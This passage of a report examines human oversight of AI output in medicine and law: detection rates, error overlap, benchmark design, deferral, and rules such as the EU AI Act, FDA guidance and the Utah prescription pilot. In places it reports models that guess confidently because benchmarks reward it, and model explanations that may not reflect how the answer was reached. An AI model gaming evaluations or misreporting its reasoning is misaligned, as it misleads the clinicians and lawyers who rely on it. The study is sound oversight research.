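Reviewer A removes about two-thirds of the harm despite adding errors. A hospital that counted only errors would wrongly keep reviewer B, who removes errors but adds harm.

### Whether people catch fewer errors as models improve

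If the detection rate stayed the same, a better model would always leave fewer errors. But people may check less when they expect to find fewer errors. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models this as an economic choice. A worker can make an effort and be sure of the right decision, or follow the tool with no effort. A rational worker makes the effort only when the tool is likely enough to be wrong. If that threshold is 10 per cent and the tool is wrong 12 per cent of the time, the worker checks everything and no errors remain. If the tool is wrong 8 per cent of the time, the worker checks nothing and all the errors remain. In this model, results are perfect with either a useless tool or a perfect one, but can be worse with a tool in between.

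Dell'Acqua tested the idea in hiring rather than law or medicine, with prediction algorithms instead of language models. He hired 181 professional recruiters to read 44 job applications each and decide whether each applicant's mathematical ability was high enough for an interview. The applications described real people who had taken an international skills test, so every decision had a right answer. Some recruiters had no tool, and the others had one that was right about 75 per cent, 85 per cent or almost 100 per cent of the time. Their instructions stated the tool's accuracy. The results cover the last 32 applications, after a practice period.

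| | No tool | 75% tool | 85% tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds spent on each application | 20 | 30 | 19 |
| Recommendations followed | – | 53% | 74% |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% |
| Tool's errors that recruiters corrected | – | about 95% | about 52% |
| Tool's correct answers that they spoiled | – | about 31% | about 22% |

The last two rows are rough estimates calculated from the averages above them. Each decision was a yes or a no, so a recruiter who rejected a recommendation changed a wrong answer to a right one or the reverse. The estimates suggest that recruiters were much less likely to catch the better tool's mistakes. Less effort may not be the only cause, because the two tools made different mistakes and the weaker tool's may have been easier to see. The 95 per cent figure is also surprisingly high for people who were right only 72 per cent of the time on their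 own.

The evidence is weaker for the experiment's best-known claim, that recruiters with the worse tool made better decisions. The difference in correct decisions was one percentage point and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). It was borderline significant only on a ten-point scale that also counted the recruiters' confidence. In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, though he is more hopeful about the differences in time and effort. He also notes that the instructions described the tools differently, using words such as "very pleased" and "pleased", so the percentages may not have caused the effect.

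Collins would remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one, because the better tool was right 85 per cent of the time alone and about 74 per cent after recruiters had reviewed its answers. The review formula supports the same conclusion. With the detection and spoiling rates in the table, these recruiters would improve only a tool that was wrong more than about 29 per cent of the time, and this one was wrong 15 per cent of the time. The recruiters had only the application, however, whereas a doctor can examine the patient and a lawyer can question the client, so both may know things that the model does not.

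A fall in detection doesn't justify choosing a worse model either. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* sensibly warns against reading its results as advice to use worse tools, though it calls them "clear and striking", which is too strong for the accuracy figures. It suggests that designers mark borderline cases as uncertain so that people know where to look. The first table supports the warning against worse tools. With the weaker model and a detection rate of 50 per cent, 6.8 per cent of answers were wrong after review. With the better model, the figure would be 5.9 per cent even if reviewers noticed no errors and still spoiled 2 per cent of correct answers. Falling detection can cancel the benefit of a better model only when the improvement is smaller than this one.

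None of the trials with doctors or lawyers described so far compared how many errors different groups caught when they used models of different accuracy. How much a model's accuracy affects the number of errors reviewers catch is therefore unknown in both professions.

### Why the most accurate model may not be the best partner

Accuracy also matters more on some cases than on others. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, consider a person who sees a recommendation with a confidence score and either accepts it or solves the case alone. A correct decision earns 1 point, a wrong one costs β points, and solving the case costs λ points in effort. If the person solves a share a of cases correctly, accepting is the better choice when the model's confidence is at least

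a − λ / (1 + β)

In an invented example where the person is always right, effort is weighted at 0.5 and the penalty for an error is 1, the threshold for using the model is 75 per cent. The person ignores the model below that threshold, so improving it there has no benefit. In this example, the less accurate model works better in combination with the person.

| 100 cases | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
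| Overall accuracy | 85% | 81% |
| Confident answers, which the person accepts | 57 right, 3 wrong | 78 right, 2 wrong |
| Uncertain answers, which the person ignores | 28 right, 12 wrong | 3 right, 17 wrong |
| Team's score | 57 − 3 + (40 × 0.5) = 74 | 78 − 2 + (20 × 0.5) = 86 |

Model B performs poorly on the uncertain cases, but nobody uses its answers to them. It gives the reviewer 20 fewer cases to handle and lets through one fewer error.

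The experiments only weakly support this argument. Bansal and colleagues trained small classifiers, some for accuracy and some directly for the team's expected score, which relies on the model's own probabilities. They simulated a person who always followed the threshold, and tested two kinds of classifier on four real datasets, including one on deaths in hospital. Training for the team raised the expected score in six of the eight comparisons but lowered the actual score, calculated by counting right and wrong decisions, in all eight. On the hospital data, one classifier's expected score rose from 0.694 to 0.760 while its actual score fell from 0.800 to 0.765.

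Bansal and colleagues report this mismatch and attribute it to the difficulty of training directly for the score that matters. An exhaustive search on simplified versions of the data found some models with slightly higher actual scores, so the most accurate model is not always the best partner. But the gains were small, and the study did not test the models with people. The researchers also warn that their rule would be dangerous in practice if people stopped thinking about confident recommendations, because a model can be confidently wrong in ways nobody expected. A hospital choosing between two models would therefore benefit from asking how often each is wrong when it is confident, since those are the answers staff will accept.

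### Errors that people and models share

A second opinion helps only if it is right when the first is wrong. Error overlap, the extent to which a person and a model are wrong on the same cases, therefore limits what review can achieve. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose that each hospital measure it before adopting a language model. In their "paired-error audit", clinicians record a diagnosis and plan before seeing the model's answer. A fixed version of the model then works from the same information, and assessors mark both against a standard set in advance. These are the results in their hypothetical example of 1,000 cases:

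| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 |

The clinician is wrong in 95 cases (9.5 per cent) and the model in 75 (7.5 per cent). If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.095 × 0.075 = 0.71 per cent of cases, or about 7. In the audit, both are wrong in 15 cases (1.5 per cent), 2.1 times as many. The 95 per cent confidence interval, 0.9 to 2.5 per cent, lies above 0.71 per cent, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

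The table also shows how much the final error rate depends on how disagreements between the clinician and the model are resolved. A clinician who always kept the first answer would be wrong in 9.5 per cent of cases, and one who always adopted the model's answer in 7.5 per cent. Someone who chose correctly in every disagreement would be wrong in 1.5 per cent, the lowest rate possible when choosing between the two answers. Amoei and colleagues recommend sending disagreements to an independent second clinician. If that clinician chose correctly in 80 per cent of the 140 disagreements, the final error rate would be 4.3 per cent.

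Overlap between the clinician's errors and the model's also limits the detection rate. The clinician was right in 60 of the 75 cases that the model got wrong. A reviewer who judged the model's answers only against their own diagnosis could therefore catch at most 80 per cent of the errors, and would need to look something up to catch the rest.

#### Why errors overlap

People and AI can find the same cases hard. Amoei and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment that ran 27 independently written versions of a program through a million tests each. The versions failed on the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. They also cite a study of mammograms in which the lesions that radiologists found difficult were difficult for AI too. A language model can also repeat doctors' mistakes because people who made those mistakes wrote much of its training text.

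Rare facts are another likely source of errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, a model that has only learned to predict text should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The result applies to facts that follow no pattern, and later training or retrieval can reduce the errors. A drug side effect that appears in only one case report is similar, and few doctors will have heard of it either.

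Zöller and colleagues (2025) compared physicians and language models on 2,133 written cases. According to Amoei and colleagues' summary of the study, physicians' errors differed more from models' errors than different models' errors did from one another. This favours having a person, rather than a second model, check a model's answers. The benefit shrinks when the person and the model can influence each other, for example when the model answers second and copies the doctor's diagnoses.

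When a person and a model make different errors, the benefit also depends on the person choosing the better of their two answers, and in practice much of it is lost at that step. Amoei and colleagues cite a 2026 meta-analysis of clinical studies by Wang and colleagues, in which teams of people and language models did not reliably outperform the better of the two alone. The kidney trial fits this pattern, since doctors who used GPT-5 scored lower than GPT-5 alone.

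#### The limits of the audit

The audit is a proposal. Amoei and colleagues know of no hospital that has published such a table for its own cases, and they have not produced one themselves.

It would also need far more cases than most hospitals could assess. They suggest, for example, rejecting a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected if the errors were independent. They calculate that a clinician and model with independent errors would pass this test in only 3 per cent of audits with 1,000 cases and 60 per cent of audits with 20,000. They accept that an audit is inconclusive if its confidence interval includes the threshold, and would then have the hospital assess more cases or restrict the model's use.

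Independence may be too strict a standard. The model in the example fails the test, yet it is right in 80 of the 95 cases that the clinician gets wrong. A hospital can judge a model's value better from the number of clinicians' errors it could correct and the number of new errors it would introduce than from the ratio to independence.

The audit is more persuasive for comparing two versions of a model. Amoei and colleagues use the term "complementarity drift" for when a model becomes more accurate but less useful as a second opinion. Suppose an update reduces the model's errors from 75 to 50, but 30 of the 50 are now on cases the clinician also gets wrong. The same second clinician, still right in 80 per cent of disagreements, would now leave 4.7 per cent of cases wrong instead of 4.3 per cent. An ordinary benchmark would show only an improvement, because the model's own error rate would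 have fallen from 7.5 to 5 per cent.

### How a flawed test distorts both

The error rate in all these calculations has to come from a test, and tests miss errors. If a model is wrong 10 per cent of the time and the test misses 40 per cent of its errors, the measured error rate is 6 per cent. Suppose reviewers correct 25 per cent of errors and change 2 per cent of correct answers to wrong ones. Review then helps only when the model is wrong more than 7.4 per cent of the time. It would reduce this model's error rate from 10 to 9.3 per cent, but a hospital that believed the test would calculate that review increases the rate from 6 to 6.4 per cent, and might stop it.

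A test can also rank models wrongly if it misses a larger share of one model's errors than another's. For example, if a model has a true error rate of 10 per cent and the test misses 40 per cent of its errors, its measured error rate is 6 per cent. It then appears more accurate than a model with a true error rate of 8 per cent and a measured rate of 6.4 per cent, because the test missed only 20 per cent of the second model's errors. This could easily happen with medical rubrics, since planted errors were less likely to lower the score when a stronger model had written the answer.

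If the hospital then used the same test to judge its reviewers, correcting errors that the test misses would not improve their scores. Reviewers who were good at spotting wrong doses would seem to contribute little if the rubric rarely covered doses. A model's reported accuracy can also change how carefully people review its output. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study knew how accurate their tool was supposed to be, and those who expected fewer errors spent less time looking for them. If a hospital tells its doctors that a model is 94 per cent accurate when the true figure is 90, they may check its output less than they should.

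#### Tests that reward guessing

A test also affects the model itself, because developers choose and train models to do well on it. Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests teach models to guess. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs c points, and "I don't know" scores zero. A model with probability p of being right can expect p − (1 − p)c points from answering, which is more than zero only if

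p > c / (1 + c)

| Cost of a wrong answer (c) | Answering pays if confidence is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

The first row describes ordinary accuracy, under which even a random guess is better than answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit at best.

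*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same researchers, shows the effect on four leading models. The researchers asked the models 4,326 short factual questions from SimpleQA, a general benchmark. They then added a safeguard in which the model answered each question twice and declined it if it judged the two answers inconsistent. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores.

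| Model | Right answers, without → with the safeguard | Wrong answers, without → with the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The safeguard removed between a third and two-thirds of the wrong answers, but it also lowered every model's accuracy. A developer aiming for a high place on an accuracy ranking would leave it out. A doctor would probably want it, because a reviewer can act on "I don't know" immediately but has to notice that an answer is wrong before correcting it.

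Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and otherwise decline. When they did this, the safeguard improved the scores of all four models at every penalty they tried, including zero. Without the safeguard, stating the penalty did not make these models cautious enough. All four scored below zero when a wrong answer lost 3 or 9 points, so they would have done better by never answering.

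The researchers acknowledge some weaknesses in the proposal. People rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers. Sorting answers into right, wrong and declined also ignores how serious an error is, and that an answer about a drug, for example, may be partly right. SimpleQA doesn't involve patients or clients, so the experiment can't show how much a hospital or law firm would gain. Most of the researchers worked at OpenAI, which sells such models, but their argument counts against the accuracy scores that companies advertise.

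Choosing c, the penalty for a wrong answer, also means judging how much harm an error would do, which a developer can't do for everyone. A client may lose the whole case because of a wrong answer about a filing deadline, but a wrong guess at a judge's middle name does no harm. Lawyers and doctors would have to set the penalty for their own kinds of question.

### Deferral

If a model declines a question, someone still has to answer it. Under a deferral rule, the software decides which cases to send to a person and lets the model handle the rest. In Bansal and colleagues' example, the person decides when to use the model. Amoei and colleagues cite Dvijotham and colleagues (2023), who trained an AI system when to defer to clinicians to make the team more accurate.

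A simple rule is to defer a case to a person when the model is more likely than the person to be wrong, with some allowance for the person's time. This invented example has 1,000 cases of three kinds.

| Kind of case | Number | Model's errors | Doctor's errors | Who decides under deferral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 600 | 6 | 18 | Model |
| Ambiguous | 300 | 30 | 24 | Doctor |
| Rare disease | 100 | 30 | 15 | Doctor |
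| **All cases** | 1,000 | 66 | 57 | **45 errors in total** |

With deferral, the model and the doctor together make fewer errors than either would alone, and the doctor sees 400 cases instead of 1,000. The doctor also judges those 400 cases without having read the model's opinion, which avoids automation bias on them.

The gain depends on the model, the measurements and the doctor. The model has to be better than the doctor on the cases it keeps, and the confidence score has to identify the cases on which the model is worse. If the score were high for every rare disease, the model would keep those cases too, and the total would rise to 60 errors, more than the 57 the doctor would make without the model. The doctor also has to stay good at the remaining cases, which are now all difficult. If tiredness raised the doctor's errors on them from 39 to 52, the total would be 58, which is also more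 than without the model.

Like abstention, deferral is of little use to someone who has no professional to turn to.

The six errors in the routine cases would reach patients without anyone reading them first. Under ordinary review, a doctor would have had a chance to notice them. The hospital could have a doctor read a random tenth of the model's routine answers, but that sample would contain, on average, fewer than one of the six errors.

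## What the rules require of accuracy, testing and human oversight

The law partly determines whether a hospital may send a model's routine answers to patients without staff reading them first. Some rules require developers to provide evidence of accuracy, and others require that a person be able to overrule the software. The medical and legal professions' own rules hold the doctor or lawyer responsible for the result.

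### Which uses are high-risk in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, still a draft when Hung and colleagues wrote their paper, became law in 2024. Its main duties on accuracy and human oversight apply only to "high-risk" systems. A medical system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess under device law. Software that supplies information for diagnosis or treatment usually needs such an assessment. Any other system is high-risk if its intended purpose appears in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses.

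These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The two groups now have different dates:

| Category | Examples in medicine and law | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | Ranking emergency calls, emergency triage, pricing health insurance, helping a judge apply the law to a case | 2 December 2027 |
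| Products covered by Annex I | Diagnostic software that needs an outside assessment as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |

A system on the market before its compliance date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

Most tools for private lawyers fall outside the high-risk category. Annex III covers systems that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), this excludes tools for the parties and their lawyers because they do not act on a court's behalf. A model would be high-risk if it drafted a judge's reasoning but not if it drafted a brief the judge relied on, although an invented case could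 appear in either document.

Tools for judges are harder to classify. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a keyword search of past decisions is not high-risk, but a system that reads the facts of a case and suggests precedents is. The Commission would also exempt a tool that compares a judge's finished draft with the case file and lists factual points the draft has not addressed, because it only improves work that a person has already done. Such a tool could catch omissions, but if it missed one, it could wrongly reassure the judge, as the breast-screening prompts apparently did with readers. The Commission notes in the guidelines' *general principles* (2026) that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

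Whether a system is high-risk depends on the purpose for which the provider offers it. A general chatbot is therefore not high-risk merely because a law clerk might draft an order with it, as Judge Wingate's clerk did with Perplexity. But a European court that adopted a chatbot for that purpose could become its provider under Article 25 of the Act and take on the provider's duties. Adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk category, because the Commission treats human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems.

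In medicine, a tool that only drafts clinical notes may fall outside the high-risk category if its provider offers it as a way to save time. Yet doctors in a study by Asgari and colleagues found errors in such notes that could have changed a patient's diagnosis or treatment.

### What Articles 15 and 14 ask for

*Article 15* in the European Commission's edition of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently throughout their lifetime. Providers must state the level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. The article does not set a minimum score or prescribe a metric, but leaves the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods.

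A provider's declaration of accuracy is useful to a hospital only if it reports a metric relevant to the hospital's work. A provider could report a high score on a rubric benchmark, and the hospital would still learn little about how often the model gives wrong doses. Technical standards may eventually address this by specifying what providers must measure.

*Article 14*, in the European Commission's edition, requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Providers must also supply the system in a form that enables overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias.

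Awareness of automation bias is a low standard. Even the trained physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial did much worse with wrong advice than with correct advice. A provider could put a warning about it on every screen and still not know how many errors users catch.

*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, adds that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can explain the risk, but the hospital decides whether a doctor has ten seconds or ten minutes to review each draft. Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but sets no minimum review time. The 2026 amendment also softened a separate training duty, so organisations that use AI must now take measures to support their staff's learning about it, where before they had to ensure that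 staff knew enough.

Article 14 sets a stricter rule for identifying people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. This requirement does not apply to medical or legal uses of language models. Even for biometric identification, the Act does not require anyone to measure how often the two people are right.

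### The American test for decision-support software

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. A 2016 law exempts decision-support software that meets four criteria, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains in its current version of 29 January:

1. The software does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
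2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decision and does not replace or direct the professional's judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software.

Software that meets all four criteria is not a device, so its developer does not have to show the FDA that it is accurate before selling it. The exemption relies instead on the possibility of human review. It does not cover software that makes recommendations to patients, although the FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements against some low-risk products.

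The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by describing in plain language how the software works, the data behind it and the results of clinical validation. The output should also show which facts about the patient the software used and which were missing. In one of the agency's examples, a program that lists treatments for kidney failure meets the criterion because it identifies the practice guidelines it follows and shows how the patient's details match those guidelines. Another program, which ranks treatments for depression from a database of clinical studies, fails the criterion and is therefore a device, because it does not supply the full reports or identify the studies that best match the patient.

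Unlike a language model, neither program generates its own explanations. Ashoo points out that a model generates its explanation in the same way as the rest of its answer, so the explanation may not accurately describe how the model reached its conclusion. None of the FDA's examples covers this case, so it has to be decided under the general criteria.

Suppose a model recommends a blood thinner with the explanation that "current guidelines favour this drug for patients with this risk profile". On the FDA's wording, this explanation alone should fail because it gives the doctor nothing to check the recommendation against. If the output instead quotes a guideline with its date, lists the patient's age and kidney function, and states that the patient's weight is missing from the record, the doctor can compare the recommendation with the guideline. That version has a much stronger case for passing,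 provided the developer also describes the data and validation.

A doctor can check whether the guideline supports the drug even if the model chose it for another reason. Omissions are harder to catch. The FDA says the inputs should not omit material information, but a doctor who sees only the patient information the model selected can't tell whether it left out, for example, a recent bleed.

The FDA excludes software for critical, time-sensitive decisions from the exemption because a professional is unlikely to have time to examine the basis for the software's recommendations. In its examples of other software, the FDA assumes that the professional has enough time and training. Developers may need to test "in some cases" whether their product meets the fourth criterion in practice. The guidance is not binding, and developers may use other approaches.

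### Decisions reserved for clinicians

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, regulates the software that health insurers use in deciding whether a treatment is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or change care based on medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may make that decision, and they must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. The insurer must also periodically review the software's performance and outcomes to make it as accurate and reliable as possible.

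The law specifies who decides and what they must consider. It does not set a minimum time for each case or require the insurer to count how often its physicians overrule a wrong recommendation. A physician who approved every denial the software suggested would break the law only if they failed to consider the patient's circumstances, which is hard to prove from a signature.

Utah is testing the opposite approach, in which software will eventually act before any clinician reviews its decisions. Since January 2026, an AI system from Doctronic has handled requests to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that it covers 192 drugs. The system checks for warning signs and drug interactions, and sends doubtful cases to a physician. It is not allowed to start a new prescription, change a treatment plan or handle controlled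 substances.

The amount of review falls as the pilot proceeds. In phase one, for the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy, and Doctronic reports the decisions to the state every month, according to Healthesystems. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians will review the decisions afterwards. Medical Economics (2026) instead describes the first phase as 250 decisions in each class of drug. The difference matters because 250 patients spread over 192 drugs would be little more than one per drug, too few to reveal a problem with any of them.

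Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. It sent the other 28 per cent to a physician, TechTarget reports. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, so the state has begun an independent review. Utah's medical licensing board had asked for the pilot to be suspended. The state's AI office replied that physicians were still checking every recommendation, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations*.

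An agreement rate of 91 per cent does not show how well the system or the physicians performed. Suppose physicians review 1,000 recommended renewals and reject 90, which gives 91 per cent agreement. If only those 90 were unsuitable, the physicians caught every error. If 300 were unsuitable, including those 90, they caught 30 per cent of the errors and approved the other 210.

As a rough estimate, if the rates stay the same in phase two and each of the 1,000 patients makes one request, the system will recommend about 720 renewals, and physicians will disagree with about 65 of them. By the time a physician disagrees, the patient may already have the medicine, unless a pharmacist has questioned the renewal. Many of these disagreements may be minor, such as when a physician would have preferred a blood test first, but the published percentages do not show how many.

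### The duties of doctors and lawyers

The Federation of State Medical Boards represents the bodies that license and discipline doctors in the United States. Its April 2024 policy, quoted by Ashoo, makes the physician "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and accountable for any harm. Under the policy, a physician who cannot explain how a complex system reached its recommendation is still expected to interpret the output and justify the decision. A brief from the US healthcare research agency AHRQ calls the clinician the "final filter" and cautions that people are not always effective and consistent reviewers. The federation's policy assigns responsibility for an error but does not address whether the physician could have noticed it.

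The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, gives lawyers more detailed advice based on the association's model rules of conduct, though each state decides what binds its own lawyers. How much a lawyer must check a model's output depends on the tool and the task. Before filing anything in court, a lawyer must review the model's analysis and citations and correct any errors, including invented cases and failures to include controlling authority. Lawyers who bill by the hour may charge for the time they spend checking, but not for the hours the tool saved.

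For large sets of documents, the opinion allows a lawyer to test the tool instead of reading everything. A lawyer who needs summaries of many long contracts can check a sample of the tool's summaries against the contracts and, if they are accurate, rely on the remaining summaries. This is one of the few places where a professional rule treats measured accuracy as a reason for less review. The opinion sets no sample size. If a lawyer checks 60 summaries out of 1,000 and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be almost 5 per cent, or nearly 50 summaries.

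Court rules on AI use in filings mostly restate older duties. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a proper basis. The rule applies to briefs written with ChatGPT and to people without a lawyer. Some judges have added their own requirements, which still differ from court to court. In 2023, Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, ordered lawyers to certify either that generative AI had drafted no part of a filing or that a person had checked the AI's text against printed reports or a traditional legal database. The Fifth Circuit considered requiring a similar certificate in its own cases but decided against it in 2024.

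A certificate may remind a lawyer to check and makes it easier for a judge to impose a penalty afterwards. But it doesn't prove that the lawyer checked, since the Louisiana lawyer who filed Claude's corrections without reading them could also have signed one.

Rules for the courts' own staff are newer. California's Rule 10.430, adopted in 2025, requires any court that permits generative AI to have a policy that staff must take reasonable steps to verify the AI's output. Such a policy would cover a clerk who uses an AI search tool to draft an order.

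### What each rule requires someone to prove

| Rule | About the software | About the person |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 15 and 14 | An appropriate level of accuracy, with the metrics declared | Has the means to understand, override and stop the system |
| FDA criteria for software that is not a device | No proof to the FDA before sale; validation results available to the clinician | Can review the basis of a recommendation |
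| California SB 1120 | Periodic review of performance and outcomes | Is licensed and considers the individual patient |
| Utah pilot, phase one | Monthly figures on renewals and refusals | Reviews every renewal before it takes effect |
| Medical boards' policy | No set level of accuracy | Can justify the decision and answers for harm |
| ABA Formal Opinion 512 | Enough testing or experience to justify relying on it | Checks as much as the tool and task require |
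| Federal Rule 11 | Nothing | Made a reasonable inquiry before signing |

None of these rules requires measuring what share of a system's errors people detect. The AI Act's wording comes closest, because people who can oversee a system "effectively" ought to notice its errors. A future standard could require providers to demonstrate this. The FDA's usability tests could include the same measurement, but the guidance does not call for it.

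Utah could measure a detection rate with little extra work, because its physicians already review every renewal in phase one. The state could add invented requests with a known problem, such as a new drug that interacts dangerously with the old one, and count how many the physicians stop before they reach a pharmacy. If the physicians stopped 18 of 20, the 95 per cent confidence interval for their detection rate would be about 68 to 99 per cent. This range is wide, but the 91 per cent agreement rate does not measure detection.

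## The arguments over what should come first

Utah's pilot will eventually let software renew prescriptions before a physician checks its decisions. People who put accuracy first welcome this because they expect a good enough model to do better without a reviewer. Others would put metrics first, since nobody can tell whether a model or its reviewer is good enough until someone has measured both in real use. Those who put human control first believe that some errors will always remain and that a person must be accountable for them. Few people hold only one of these views, and Hung and colleagues asked for all three improvements at once. But a hospital or legislature still has to decide what to require before patients or clients depend on a model.

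### Accuracy first

In August 2026, the medical journal *JAMA* published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and the investor Vinod Khosla. Medical associations want AI to stay in a supporting role. Emanuel and his co-authors reply that, in medicine's cognitive work, "AI-alone medical care is likely to be better" than care from physicians, with or without AI. They define this work as taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment according to guidelines and managing chronic disease, and they expect software to be ready to do some of it alone by 2030.

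Their case against mandatory review has two premises. The first is that models already match or beat physicians at these tasks and will pull further ahead, because models keep improving while physicians who rely on them lose skill. The second is that adding a person makes the results worse once a model is consistently better than that person.

Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes the evidence for the second premise, a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Pairing people with AI improved results when the people were better than the AI and worsened them when the AI was better. One likely cause is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a program's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. About three-quarters of studies on the subject found it, and it was strongest among experts.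 This pattern is consistent with the trials in which GPT-4 and GPT-5 alone diagnosed better than the doctors who used them.

But the experiments measured average performance, which can fall even when a reviewer prevents severe harm. The meta-analysis therefore supports dropping the reviewer only where errors do roughly equal harm, or where someone has counted severe errors separately.

The evidence for the first premise comes mostly from tests without real patients. In 159 simulated consultations, physicians gave Google's AMIE favourable ratings for drawing out the patient's complaint 97 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for human physicians. OpenAI's o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60 per cent of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9 per cent of a 302-case subset. A randomised trial from 2023 is more persuasive because it involved people with type 2 diabetes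 and measured a result that mattered to them. Those who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. However, insulin adjustments are unusually easy to check, since a blood sugar reading soon shows whether the last dose was too high or too low.

John Whyte, who runs the American Medical Association (AMA), objects that many of the studies in the essay are simulations rather than blinded trials, according to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*. *Beyond autonomy* notes that in its first well-known test AMIE worked only by text, had unlimited time and carried no responsibility for a patient. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, the physician Sumant Ranji argues that decades of work on hospital quality have shown that doing better on measurable steps does not necessarily mean better care. He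 cites a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics in which a language model improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failure, the main outcome. Clinicians made the decisions in that trial, so it did not test AI alone, but it does show that documentation can improve without patients doing better.

Emanuel and his co-authors concede that most of their evidence is simulated, and they mention a few recent studies in which physicians matched or beat AI, including on cases with atypical features, where one would expect rare and severe errors. Emanuel replies to critics that ChatGPT is less than four years old and that the forecast concerns the next four years. In *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, Emanuel and Khosla call for medicine "to experiment with models that put AI in control".

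Their reply supports running trials in which a model treats real patients alone, under close supervision. It doesn't show which tasks a hospital should automate before those trials have results. Ideally, independent researchers would run the trials, because Neal Khosla heads Curai Health, an online clinic that treats patients with AI, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI.

#### Dividing the work

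Pranav Rajpurkar, an AI researcher at Harvard, and the cardiologist Eric Topol accept much of the same evidence but would keep doctors involved. In a *New York Times* essay excerpted in Guts and Growth's *The Future of Medicine* (2025), they wrote that research suggests "A.I. is outperforming doctors, even when they use it as a tool". They blame the arrangement in which doctors and AI do the same job. "Radiologists don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves," Rajpurkar says in the Radiological Society of North America's article *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*. He does not think complete automation is the best answer either.

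He and Topol propose three ways to divide the work. The legal examples in the table are constructed to match them.

| Arrangement | In radiology | In law |
|---|---|---|
| AI first | Software prepares the patient's background from the records, then the radiologist reads the scan | Software summarises the documents, then the lawyer decides what to argue |
| Professional first | The radiologist reads the scan, then software drafts the report | The lawyer decides the argument, then software drafts the brief |
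| Case allocation | Software clears normal scans and sends abnormal ones to the radiologist | Software approves contracts that match the firm's template and sends the others to a lawyer |

Case allocation is the only arrangement that removes the professional from some cases. Like other forms of deferral, it leaves nobody to read a scan the software wrongly clears. When AI goes first, the professional may never learn what the summary left out. Rajpurkar expects hospitals to mix the arrangements. A trauma centre might let AI go first on chest X-rays at night and have the doctor go first when teaching junior staff. The scheme is still a proposal, and he and Topol want pilot programmes to test it.

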